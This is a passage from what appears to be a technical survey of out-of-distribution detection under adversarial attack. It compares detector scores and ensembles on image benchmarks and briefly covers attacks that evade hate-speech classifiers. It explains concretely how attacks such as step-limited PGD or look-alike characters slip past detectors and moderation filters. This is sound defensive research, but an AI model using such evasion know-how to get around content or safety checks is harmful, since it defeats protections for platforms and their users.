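| Strong attack | (1, 18, 0) | 1.00 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
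| Minimal attack | (3.0, 3.1, 0) | 0.51 | 3.8 | 0.77 |

Softmax confidence and energy both rank the strongly attacked image as more in-distribution than the original. They rank the minimally attacked image as less in-distribution than the original, so a threshold can detect it.

PGD doesn't stop when the label changes, because the loss can still rise. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability. For the original image, the second and third classes have probabilities of 0.018 and 0.007, so raising the second logit increases the loss 2.7 times as fast as raising the third. At the class boundary, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.02, and the ratio is 22. So once one wrong class leads, further steps concentrate on that class and tend to produce a single very large logit. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image, so it can't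 adjust as the probabilities change, which probably explains why output scores could still detect many FGSM images.

Because of this reversal, flipping the sign of the score would catch the strong attack, but it would also accept most natural OOD images, which tend to have low energy scores. Flagging both unusually low and unusually high scores would cover both cases, but it would split the permitted false alarms between the two ends.

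Even this fails against an attack of intermediate strength. If the attack stops at (1, 5, 0), the logits of the first two classes are swapped, so the image has exactly the same confidence and energy as the original. Any score that depends only on the logits and treats all classes alike is therefore the same for both images. An attacker could reach this point by limiting the number of steps, without knowing anything about the detector.

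The size of the reversal varied between datasets. Under PGD, the AUROC of energy was 39.6% on CIFAR-10, 24.5% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. A likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 classifier, with 95% accuracy compared with 77% and 76% for the other two, is already very confident about most ordinary images, so attacked images can't exceed their scores as easily. ImageNet inputs also contain about 49 times as many pixel values as CIFAR images, which lets an attacker combine more small changes.

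*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern for a model that estimates the density of the training data. As the permitted change per pixel grew, the estimated density of PGD images rose, until they became almost undetectable. The model still detected PGD images with some reliability when the attack limited the Euclidean size of the change instead.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

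DeepFool images resemble the minimal attack in the example. But an uncertain prediction is suspicious only if the classifier is usually certain. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence detected DeepFool images with an AUROC of 86.9%, the best of all 16 scores, but its AUROC was only 65.9% on CIFAR-100 and 60.8% on ImageNet. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs are hard to classify, so a confidence of 0.51 doesn't distinguish them from an attack.

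Lorenz and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to make heat maps of the regions that most influence the classifier's decision. They compared the maps for an original image and its attacked version, both pixel by pixel and by overall structure. The DeepFool attack left the maps very similar on all the datasets and networks, although many individual images still showed clear differences.

They propose adding such a difference to the definition of adversarial OOD inputs, so that an attacked image must keep its content but change the classifier's attention map. The DeepFool results make this criterion doubtful. Nearly any change to the pixels alters the map slightly, so requiring any difference at all would exclude almost nothing, while requiring a large difference would exclude many successful attacks.

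### Why the Mahalanobis score behaves differently

The Mahalanobis score reached 99.95% under PGD in the study by Lorenz and colleagues, but it averaged only 69.6% on natural OOD images in the study by Dadalto and colleagues, the lowest of the 14 scores they tested. Both studies used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but their setups differ and Lorenz and colleagues didn't test natural OOD images, so the two figures may come from different versions of the score.

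Lorenz and colleagues attribute the score's resistance to its use of the covariance matrix. Two mechanisms could explain how this helps against PGD.

First, a strong attack can overshoot the wrong class. Suppose the features of dog photographs average 5 in the direction that raises the "dog" logit, with a standard deviation of 1. If PGD moves a cat photograph to 18 in that direction, the logit is huge and the energy score rates the image as clearly in-distribution. But the image is 13 standard deviations from the average dog, so the Mahalanobis score rates it as far out-of-distribution. The nearest-neighbour score scales feature vectors to length one, which removes much of the overshoot. For example, (18, 1.8) and (5, 0.5) become the same vector. That may be why the nearest-neighbour score reached only 55.7%.

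The second mechanism involves directions in which the features hardly vary. Suppose there are 2,000 such directions, roughly the number of features in a ResNet-50's last layer. An ordinary image adds 1 on average to the squared distance in each direction, so the total is about 2,000. If the directions are independent and the features follow a normal distribution, the total has a standard deviation of 63. The next table shows how three inputs would change the total.

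| Input | Shift in features | Added to the squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural OOD image | 6 standard deviations in one other direction | 36 | 66% |
| Strong attack | 0.5 standard deviations in each of the 2,000 | 500 | almost 100% |
| Minimal attack | 0.05 standard deviations in each of the 2,000 | 5 | 52% |

Ordinary variation in the 2,000 directions hides the natural OOD image's one informative shift, as Ren and colleagues found with real features. The strong attack's shifts are small in each direction but add up, even though the attack may have moved the features very little in Euclidean distance. If each of the 2,000 directions has a standard deviation of 0.01, the attack moves the features by only 0.22 in total, whereas the natural OOD image moves them by 6 if the informative direction has a standard deviation of 1. The minimal attack's shifts are too small to detect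 even when combined.

These sizes are invented, but they match the measured pattern, in which detection is weak on natural OOD images, almost perfect under PGD and at chance under DeepFool. The second mechanism can't be the whole explanation, because the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts most of what the low-variance directions contribute and still reached 95.2% under PGD. Strong attacks must therefore be detectable in other directions too, and overshooting is one possible reason.

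### Scores that measure fragility

Some scores measure how easily a prediction changes, which can help them detect adversarial examples. *TriScore* includes a transform-consistency score, which compares the class probabilities for an image with those for its mirror image and for a slightly cropped version. Large differences count as evidence that the image is abnormal. An attack fits its changes to exact pixel positions, so mirroring or cropping the image can weaken the attack and shift the class probabilities.

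A photograph of woven cloth, by contrast, looks much the same when mirrored or cropped, so the prediction can be stable even though no class fits. With a ResNet-50, transform consistency had an AUROC of 72.9% on Textures, compared with 88.5% for energy. The ranking reversed under BIM, which applies FGSM repeatedly, with 68.8% for transform consistency and only 44.4% for energy.

### What a reversed score does to an ensemble

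Averaging assumes that every detector's score falls, or at least doesn't rise, on unwanted inputs. A detector that ranks unwanted inputs above normal ones hurts the ensemble more than a useless one, because it cancels the evidence from the others.

In the ResNet-50 experiment above, combining energy with transform consistency gave an AUROC of 58.8% under BIM, ten points less than transform consistency alone. The input-dependent weights in *TriScore* didn't solve the problem. They still give some weight to a score with a reversed ranking, and the full detector, which adds a third score, also reached 58.8%.

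Giving each score its own cut-off avoids this cancellation. Suppose a system uses energy and the Mahalanobis score, each converted to a z-score, and the two are independent on good inputs. The system is allowed to reject 5% of good inputs in total. It could average the scores and set the cut-off so that the lowest 5% of good inputs are rejected, or it could use the minimum rule, which rejects an input if either score falls below its own cut-off. Under the minimum rule, each cut-off is −1.95, instead of the −1.64 that a single score would have if used alone.

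The table shows the share of inputs caught, assuming that each kind of input shifts the average scores but leaves their spread unchanged.

| Input | Shift in energy | Shift in Mahalanobis | Energy alone | Mahalanobis alone | Average | Two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack | +4 | −4 | 0% | 99% | 5% | 98% |
| Minimal attack | −1.5 | 0 | 44% | 5% | 28% | 34% |
| Natural OOD image | −1.5 | −1.5 | 44% | 44% | 68% | 54% |

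Under the strong attack, the two shifts cancel exactly, so the average catches no more than random rejection would. The two alarms catch 98%, because a high energy score can't switch off the Mahalanobis alarm. The average does better on the natural OOD images because it adds up moderate evidence that wouldn't trigger either alarm by itself. Using two alarms instead of the average therefore protects against the strong attack, raising detection by 93 points in the first row, but lowers detection by 14 points in the last.

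Combining the p-values with Fisher's method is a compromise. A typical strongly attacked image in this example has p-values of 0.00003 for Mahalanobis and 0.99997 for energy. Fisher's method combines these into a p-value of 0.0004 and rejects the image, because a p-value close to 1 adds almost nothing to Fisher's statistic and can't reduce it. Averaging the two p-values gives 0.5, which misses the attack, as averaging the z-scores does.

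Fisher's method can still fail when most members have reversed rankings. Suppose 15 of 16 detectors give p-values near 1 and the last gives 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 calibration images. Fisher's statistic is then 13.8, but rejection at the 5% level requires 46.2 for 16 independent detectors. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule would still reject the image, because one p-value below 0.0031 is enough. The results under PGD on ImageNet are close to this case, with 13 of 16 scores below 50%. An ensemble of every available post-hoc score would mostly contain members that fail together.

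*TriScore* also tested combinations of existing detectors on ten attacks and four ImageNet networks. GEN, an entropy-based score, averaged 63.3% AUROC by itself. Combining it with softmax confidence and the nearest-neighbour score raised this to 66.8%, slightly above the 65.8% of the paper's own detector. Replacing the nearest-neighbour score with GradNorm gave 63.2%, no better than GEN alone. GradNorm by itself averaged 50.1%, and under masked PGD it fell to 39.9% on the ResNet-50 and 35.4% on RegNet, another convolutional network. The figures for the combinations are slightly too high because each is the best result from three combination rules.

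### A later test with ten attacks

The same experiments, published in October 2026, come closest to replicating the work by Lorenz and colleagues. They cover 15 existing detectors but not the Mahalanobis score, so they can't confirm its success under PGD. The attacks again targeted only the classifier, and those that limit the change per pixel used the same limit of 4/255.

For the ResNet-50, the results are close to the earlier study's under FGSM and DeepFool. Energy had an AUROC of 73.5% under FGSM and 61.0% under DeepFool, compared with 74.4% and 63.8% in the earlier study, and softmax confidence differed by less than half a point on both. The results differ much more under PGD, where energy had an AUROC of 49.4%, compared with 0.1% in the earlier study, and softmax confidence had 57.4%, compared with 4.1%. Energy was also near chance under masked PGD, at 52.6% compared with 10.6%.

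The size limit was the same, so it can't explain this gap. The number of steps probably isn't the full explanation either, since energy's AUROC was still only 43.7% against a 100-step version of PGD. Another result from *TriScore* suggests that the attacked images in the main comparison were milder. In a separate test on a Swin-T network, 40 steps of PGD aimed purely at the classifier left only 16% of images both misclassified and unflagged, so the detector must have flagged most of the images that fooled the classifier. In the main comparison, it flagged just 6.8% of attacked images on the same network, with the same 5% false alarm rate. The 6.8% covers all ten attacks, but the detector's AUROC for PGD alone was 62.9%, far too low for a detector that flags most of the attacked images.

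The result also depends on the network. Under PGD, energy had an AUROC of 68.3% on RegNet, 58.6% on Swin-T and 56.0% on a vision transformer. A complete reversal is therefore possible but not general. More consistently, detectors lose most of their ability to separate good inputs from unwanted ones under attack.

| Existing detector | Natural OOD | Ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CADRef | 87.1 | 59.3 |
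| GEN | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| ViM | 85.4 | 58.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.5 | 57.8 |

By average AUROC over the four networks, CADRef, which compares features with those typical of the predicted class, was the best of the 15 detectors on natural OOD images but only eighth under attack. The paper's combined detector had the highest average AUROC under attack among the single detectors and *TriScore*, but seven existing detectors beat it on natural OOD images.

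Even the higher AUROC figures correspond to low detection rates. When each of the detector's three component scores falsely flagged 5% of good images, the best one caught 13.3% of attacked images on the ResNet-50, and the combined score caught 13.2%. On RegNet, energy caught 16.9% and the combined score 10.5%. Each component caught some attacked images that the other two missed. On the ResNet-50, flagging an image whenever any of the three did would have caught between 21% and 23% of attacked images, but it could also have falsely flagged up to 15% of good ones, so it isn't necessarily an improvement.

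### Where one score works for both

Lorenz and colleagues describe a basic conflict in which detectors do well on either adversarial or natural shifts "but rarely both". However, the detectors that Lee and colleagues tuned on FGSM examples often transferred to natural OOD images, and GEN ranked second among the 15 existing detectors on both natural OOD images and attacks.

On CIFAR-10, most scores also did reasonably well against three of the four attacks:

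| Score | FGSM | PGD | Masked PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.1 | 43.6 | 74.7 | 86.9 |
| Energy | 81.0 | 39.6 | 73.8 | 84.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 85.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.2 | 84.5 | 69.9 | 79.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.7 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The relative Mahalanobis score is the strongest counterexample to the claimed conflict. Without tuning on unwanted inputs, it stayed above 75% under every attack on CIFAR-10 and above 74% on CIFAR-100, though it was much less reliable under attack on ImageNet. It also did reasonably well on natural OOD images in tests by Ren and colleagues and by Dadalto and colleagues.

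These scores still miss many attacks. At the usual threshold, the plain Mahalanobis score accepted 47.8% of PGD images on CIFAR-10, the relative version accepted 49.0%, and the energy score accepted 99.6%. A score can therefore help with both problems and still be an insufficient defence against either.

### Four levels of testing

Because most OOD benchmarks contain no adversarial examples, Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing:

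1. Test the detector on strong attacks, with settings that don't weaken them. They advise against FGSM because it takes only one step.
2. Use other networks and datasets than a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They recommend ImageNet, whose images are closer to real applications.
3. Develop a strategy against the attacker's countermeasures. For example, an attacker may replace a part of the detector that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation.
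4. Test attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, or OOD inputs altered to pass as in-distribution, until the method fails.

They want every new detector to pass through at least the first of the four levels, but they don't expect every paper to complete all four. Their own experiments cover the first two. They don't regard resistance to adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal of OOD detection.

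Their results show a weakness in the first level, because an attack that is strong against the classifier isn't necessarily hard to detect. On ImageNet, PGD fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did, yet the Mahalanobis score detected PGD images almost perfectly and FGSM images hardly at all. Testing only on PGD would make the Mahalanobis score look nearly flawless, while testing only on FGSM would make the energy score look better than it is. The first level would be more informative if it included at least one strong attack, one minimal attack, several limits on the size of the change, and natural OOD images, all on the same network. Reporting each result separately would also help anyone choosing detectors for an ensemble, since an average over attacks can hide the fact that the ranking of detectors reverses from one attack to another.

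## Ensembles built to catch adversarial examples, and some built for both

Most attacks on a classifier aim only to change its answer. An attack may produce confident logits but still disturb early-layer features, or it may leave the features looking normal but alter the image's fine texture. Detectors that examine different things should therefore catch more attacks together than any one of them alone. If three detectors each miss 20% of attacked images and their misses are independent, only 0.8% get past all three. In practice the misses overlap, and ensemble designers try to reduce the overlap.

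### Comparing an image with simplified copies

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018, gets several views from one network. It makes simplified copies of the image, for example by rounding the pixel values to fewer levels or by smoothing each pixel with its neighbours, and classifies them all. If pₖ(x) is the probability of class k for the original image and pₖ(xⱼ) is the probability for copy j, the detector computes

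d(x) = maxⱼ Σₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(xⱼ)|

and rejects the image if d(x) exceeds a threshold. Suppose an ordinary photograph has probabilities of (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and its smoothed copy has (0.93, 0.04, 0.03). The difference is 0.04. If an attacked image goes from (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) to (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the difference is 1.30. Because the detector takes the maximum, one suspicious copy is enough for rejection.

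Rounding pixel values removes some of an attack's changes and enlarges others. Reducing 256 brightness levels to 16 leaves steps of 17. If the attack moves a pixel from 100 to 108, both values round to 102 and the change disappears. If it moves a pixel from 108 to 116, the values round to 102 and 119, so the change roughly doubles. If pixel values are spread evenly and each moves by 8 levels, 47% of pixels cross a rounding boundary and the average change is still 8 levels. Rounding probably helps because it breaks up the pattern of changes that the attack fitted to the network.

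### Several attacks on the same image

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) tested feature squeezing and four other detectors with *MEAD*, a test that uses a stricter measure of success. MEAD alters each image with a group of attacks and discards the copies that don't fool the classifier. A detector succeeds on an image only if it flags every remaining copy. If a detector caught 95% of the copies from each of 13 attacks, and its misses were independent across attacks, it would succeed on only 51% of images.

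The attacks also maximise different objectives. MEAD uses the usual loss, two measures of how far the class probabilities move from their original values (the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance), and Gini impurity, which is highest when the classifier is most uncertain. The table gives average AUROC on CIFAR-10 for attacks that limit the sum of the pixel changes. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is a score based on the distances to an image's nearest neighbours.

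| Detector | Usual loss | Kullback-Leibler | Fisher-Rao | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 73.5 |
| LID | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 88.9 |

Feature squeezing is much weaker on the Gini attacks, and LID is much weaker on the other three, so a test with only one objective would give a misleading ranking of the two detectors. When feature squeezing had to catch all four kinds of attack, its AUROC was 75.4%. This is slightly higher than its result on Gini alone because the joint test also includes images on which the Gini attack fails but the others succeed.

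In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) built an ensemble for this test. They trained four small networks, one for each attack objective, to recognise PGD images from the classifier's logits. Each network k gives a probability qₖ that the input is adversarial. The ensemble's probability q is a weighted average of the qₖ, with weights chosen for each input to minimise the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between any qₖ and q.

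With only two outcomes, adversarial or not, this rule has a simple solution. The divergence grows as qₖ moves away from q in either direction, so only the lowest probability a and the highest probability b matter:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = (H(a) − H(b)) / (b − a)

where H is the entropy. If the four networks give 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.99, the ensemble gives 0.54, while a plain average gives 0.34. A single alarmed specialist therefore has more influence than it would in an average. But if the middle two networks give 0.90 and 0.95 instead, the ensemble still gives 0.54, although three of the four are now alarmed. The rule ignores agreement among the detectors between the extremes.

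The next table compares the ensemble with NSS, a detector that measures statistical regularities of natural photographs directly from the pixels. NSS had the best average result on CIFAR-10 in the MEAD tests. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, and each detector has to catch all the attacks listed in the same row at once.

| Attacks | NSS | Four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 12 attacks, each pixel changed by up to 3% | 83.0 | 82.3 |
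| 12 attacks, up to 6% | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| 13 attacks, up to 12.5% | 9.4 | 88.9 |
| DeepFool | 57.0 | 81.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.4 | 53.4 |
| Small rotations and shifts | 88.5 | 82.7 |

The largest gain, 79.5 points, comes from the Square attack, which changes square patches by random search. NSS has an AUROC of 9.4% both on the group of 13 that includes Square and on Square alone. It ranks Square's images as more natural than real photographs, and under the MEAD rule one such failure is enough to give the whole group a low score. The ensemble's advantage on DeepFool is more informative than this gain. Neither detector does much better than guessing on Carlini-Wagner images.

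When Granese and colleagues added NSS as a fifth member, the ensemble's AUROC rose from 82.3% to 89.9% in the first row and from 92.0% to 96.4% in the second. The original four members use the same logits and differ only in the attacks they were trained on, whereas NSS uses the pixels. The extended ensemble still had a lower AUROC than NSS alone on Carlini-Wagner images and on rotations and shifts.

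### ENAD: three detectors on the same layers

ENAD, from Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, combines three scores from each of four layers. One is the Mahalanobis score. Another comes from a one-class support vector machine (OCSVM), which learns a boundary around the training features. The third is LID, which uses the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

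LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, and neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. LID is higher when the neighbours lie at nearly equal distances, as they do when data spread out in many directions. Adversarial examples tend to have a higher LID than ordinary images.

A logistic regression turns the twelve scores into one probability. Its training data contain equal numbers of ordinary, randomly noised and adversarial images, with the noised ones labelled as harmless. Craighero and colleagues tested a ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN against FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Lee and colleagues had used the same 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. When each detector was fitted on the same attack used to test it, ENAD had the highest AUROC in 22 of the 24, including one tie. On DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner,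 the two harder attacks, its AUROC was 0.4 to 4.1 points higher than that of the best single detector.

They also fitted everything on FGSM and tested on the other three attacks. The table gives AUROC for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| Tested on | Fitted on | LID | Mahalanobis | OCSVM | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | BIM | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| BIM | FGSM | 31.5 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 60.3 |
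| DeepFool | DeepFool | 70.1 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 83.1 |
| DeepFool | FGSM | 70.3 | 76.8 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | 72.8 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | 72.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 84.7 |

In the second row, two members detect BIM almost perfectly, but the third ranks the images in reverse and lowers the ensemble's score to 60.3%. Across the 18 combinations with an unfamiliar attack, ENAD was best in only 7, while the OCSVM by itself was best in 9, including all six with SVHN. Craighero and colleagues describe ENAD as robust against unknown attacks because either ENAD or the OCSVM is almost always best, but a user would have to know in advance which of the two to use.

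The journal version, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2023), compares other ways of combining the detectors. An automated machine-learning system, which tries many kinds of model, never beat the logistic regression. The harder problem is therefore choosing the training attack. In a further test on the DenseNet trained on SVHN, every detector fitted on FGSM failed on high-confidence images from a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Fitting on DeepFool or the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack worked better.

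The members may also be more similar than they seem. Before fitting the OCSVM, the method rescales the features so that each direction varies equally, which makes ordinary distance in the rescaled space equal to the Mahalanobis distance. This step raised the OCSVM's AUROC from 82.6% to 90.2% in one test. The OCSVM and the Mahalanobis detector still each caught many images that the other missed, so the shape of the boundary evidently matters too.

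### Fifteen detectors for both problems

Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, vary the features as well as the scores. An attack on a classifier usually works through the average of each channel's feature map, so other summaries of the map may reveal it. The ensemble uses five summaries: the average, the maximum, a weighted sum, an average over the most active region, and the joined averages from several layers.

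For each summary, it computes softmax confidence, a Mahalanobis score and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of training points around an input with the density around its neighbours. This gives 15 scores. The paper defines softmax confidence using only the classifier's output, so its five versions should be identical, which would leave eleven distinct scores. After quantile scaling, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units combines the scores.

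The table gives AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The first two rows are OOD datasets and the others are attacks.

| Test | Softmax | Mahalanobis | LOF | Ensemble, averages only | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.3 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| FGSM | 68.7 | 73.4 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 93.0 |
| PGD | 0.8 | 86.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
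| DeepFool | 79.8 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 80.8 | 65.1 | 63.5 | 81.9 | 88.0 |
| One pixel | 75.5 | 61.2 | 55.4 | 75.4 | 82.1 |
| Square | 80.2 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 87.1 | 90.2 |

Using all five summaries instead of only the averages improves every result, by 16.7 points on FGSM and by one point on CIFAR-100. This supports the idea that attacks disturb the other summaries more than the one the classifier uses. The full ensemble also does well on natural OOD images, although the detector of Lee and colleagues did slightly better on SVHN with four of the six networks tested.

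Walkowiak and colleagues used the same design for both problems but fitted the combining network's weights separately for each test. They trained the network on 20% of the test's images, including the OOD or attacked ones, and evaluated it on the rest. In the PGD row, softmax confidence ranks almost every PGD image above the ordinary ones, so a network trained on PGD images can learn to treat high confidence as a sign of attack. For house numbers, the sign of an OOD image is low confidence. A single set of weights might handle both, since the combining network isn't linear, but Walkowiak and colleagues didn't test one. They acknowledge that such detectors do worse when the OOD inputs come from a different source than the tuning examples.

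### One setting for both: iDECODe

In *iDECODe*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) do not use unwanted inputs for fitting. They train a separate model on CIFAR-10 images to estimate how each image has been transformed. Each transformation rescales the image by up to 20%, rotates it by a multiple of 90 degrees and shifts its corners. They expect the model to estimate these settings poorly for anything other than CIFAR-10 images.

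For a new input, the detector applies n random transformations and adds up the squared errors of the model's estimates. It then converts the sum to a conformal p-value by comparing it with the sums for held-out CIFAR-10 images. Because the detector combines the errors before computing a p-value, it runs only one test and keeps the false-alarm rate within the chosen limit without correcting for multiple tests.

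| Test | AUROC, one transformation | AUROC, five transformations |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.9 | 95.7 |
| LSUN | 79.5 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| FGSM | 93.1 | 96.6 |
| BIM | 92.6 | 96.4 |
| DeepFool | 92.6 | 96.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.7 | 95.9 |

Every row uses the same model and the same kind of transformations, so this is one detector for both problems. The attacked images came from Lee and colleagues' ResNet, and the results for their DenseNet were within about a point. The Mahalanobis detector fitted on FGSM did better than this detector on FGSM and BIM but reached only 78.1% on DeepFool.

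Softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than iDECODe on some natural OOD images, with 89.9% on LSUN and 83.1% on CIFAR-100. Surprisingly, iDECODe detected slightly altered CIFAR-10 images more easily than photographs of other classes, and its AUROC was nearly the same for four attacks with very different pixel changes. The detector may respond to some disturbance that all the altered images share. Testing it on images with harmless random noise would show whether it can distinguish them from attacks. The attacks also targeted a different network from the one that computes the score, so they weren't designed to make that score look normal.

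### Several descriptions of each label

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018) train a network with up to five output branches on a shared body, and give each branch different training targets. The targets are word embeddings, which represent words as vectors so that related words have similar vectors. Each branch learns to predict the correct label's embedding, taken from a different collection of embeddings. The loss compares only the directions of the predicted and correct vectors, so it does not constrain the lengths of the predictions. The detector adds the squared lengths of the branches' outputs and rejects the input if the sum is low.

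For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, FPR95 was 7.2% for softmax confidence, 6.0% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks, 4.1% for the five-branch network and 2.4% for the one-branch version. On speech commands, three branches did slightly better than one or five. Changing the training target therefore seems to account for most of the gain, as the loss function did for the leave-out ensemble of Vyas and colleagues.

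Shalev and colleagues also report that the score detects adversarial examples well. They generated these with FGSM on another network and then tested the five-branch network on them, so the result concerns attackers with access to neither the classifier nor the detector.

### Harmful text

Some users try to fool text classifiers, for example to keep a hateful post online. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, cite an attack with look-alike characters that cut one hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. A spelling filter alone is not enough, because other attacks replace words or rephrase whole sentences.

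Their ensemble relies on an altered post keeping its meaning and on the classifiers usually recognising that meaning in other wordings. A large language model writes several paraphrases of the post, and every classifier in the ensemble scores the original and every paraphrase. Suppose one classifier gives an altered post a harmfulness probability of 0.2 and gives its three paraphrases 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, while a second gives the post 0.4 and the paraphrases 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The eight scores average 0.70, so the ensemble calls the post harmful although both classifiers accepted the original. The method could fail if the language model softens hateful wording, because that would remove the content the classifiers need.

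The full method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It initially gives more weight to a version of the post when the classifiers agree on it, and to a classifier when its answers vary little between versions. A neural network then adjusts these weights by Bayesian inference. The starting weights can favor a bad classifier, because the answers of one that is wrong about every version in the same way also vary little.

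Training alternates between updating the classifiers on adversarial posts and updating the weighting network, each while the other stays fixed. The two steps use separate data, because classifiers look more reliable on posts they were trained on. Chai and colleagues report that their system classifies hate speech, rumours and extremist posts more accurately under attack. It tries to label altered posts correctly instead of rejecting them, so it is closer to a robust classifier than to the image detectors above.

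*Stop Diverse OOD Attacks*, by Shi, Liu and colleagues, describes an ensemble of image classifiers that also changes its weights, giving more influence to the models that suit the current attack. "OOD attacks" in the title means unfamiliar kinds of adversarial attack, not inputs from unknown classes.

### Attackers who know about the ensemble

Two papers from 2017 showed that detectors can fail when the attacker takes them into account, an objection that most later ensembles have not answered. In a paper subtitled *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues tested a preprint version of feature squeezing, a group of specialist classifiers, and a combination of three separately published detectors. An attacker who took the whole ensemble into account got past each of the three with small changes to the images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini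 and Wagner tested ten individual detectors, and all ten failed against attacks designed with the detector in mind.

The small overlap between misses makes an ensemble attractive but gives little protection here. For example, the three detectors together miss 0.8% of attacked images, but if an attacker can make 500 independent altered versions of one image, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets past all three. A real attacker searches deliberately and may need far fewer attempts. Tramèr's reduction applies to the ensemble as a whole, so an ensemble that withstood every small change would imply a comparably robust classifier.

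Craighero and colleagues expected that an attacker would struggle to fool all of ENAD's different members at once. In the journal version, they argue that ENAD is at least as hard to attack through gradients as LID, but they test it on the high-confidence images instead of attacking it that way. Those images target the classifier, so they don't test whether fooling all the members is difficult. MEAD likewise assumes that attackers don't know the detection method. Even a score that is hard to differentiate gives weak protection, because an attacker can also search without gradients.

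Ensembles do improve detection when attackers use standard tools and don't know the detector. Such an attacker may choose any of a dozen attacks, and the minimax ensemble avoided the near-total failure of NSS on one of them. The most useful figure for a buyer is the system's result on its worst attack, because anyone with the right software could find that attack by accident.

How often one detector catches the images another misses is a better measure of the protection an ensemble adds than the number of detectors in it. If detectors A and B each catch 80% of attacked images, and B also catches 80% of the images A misses, the pair misses 4%. If B catches only 30% of the images A misses, the pair misses 14%, and B adds much less than its own detection rate suggests. Taking the same measurement on images made specifically to evade A would show whether B is still independent of A under that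 attack.

Combining detectors that use different information is a promising start. For example, one might use logits and another pixel statistics, or feature summaries that the classifier doesn't use. Two detectors work best together when altering an image to evade one makes the other more likely to flag it. Energy and the Mahalanobis score may form such a pair, since Lorenz and colleagues' PGD attacks on ImageNet raised energy and lowered the Mahalanobis score. Some altered images might still evade both detectors, and finding out how many requires searching for them with full knowledge of both.

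## When the attack is aimed at the OOD detector itself

An attacker who targets the OOD detector instead of the classifier can cause two kinds of error. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with a car that reads traffic signs. If an attacker alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it, the classifier has to choose a label and may call it a stop sign. The car may also fail to stop if a picture of a real stop sign is altered so that the detector rejects it. Neither alteration changes what the picture shows, so a robust detector should make the same decision as it would on the original.

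The two errors add up. For example, in-distribution inputs with scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4 and OOD inputs with scores of 7.5, 5, 3, 2 and 1 give an AUROC of 84%. If an attacker can raise every OOD score by 2.4, AUROC falls to 60%. Lowering every in-distribution score by 2.4 has the same effect. Doing both lowers AUROC to 36%, which means the OOD input scores higher than the in-distribution input in most pairs. Attacking both sides in effect doubles the permitted change, so results for one side are a poor guide to results for both.

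### A strong detector and a very small change

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked one of the best detectors of the time. The detector used a large vision transformer, pretrained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10, whose photographs look similar but show different classes. With a Mahalanobis score, the detector reached an AUROC of 97.98%, compared with about 96% for people.

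Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 images to make them look in-distribution, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level (1/255). The table compares them with unaltered CIFAR-100 images. The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a text, and the CLIP detector compares an image with the class names of both datasets.

| Score | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1 | 71.8 |
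| Mahalanobis | 98.0 | 41.3 |
| Softmax confidence | 94.3 | 27.5 |
| CLIP | 94.7 | below 10 |

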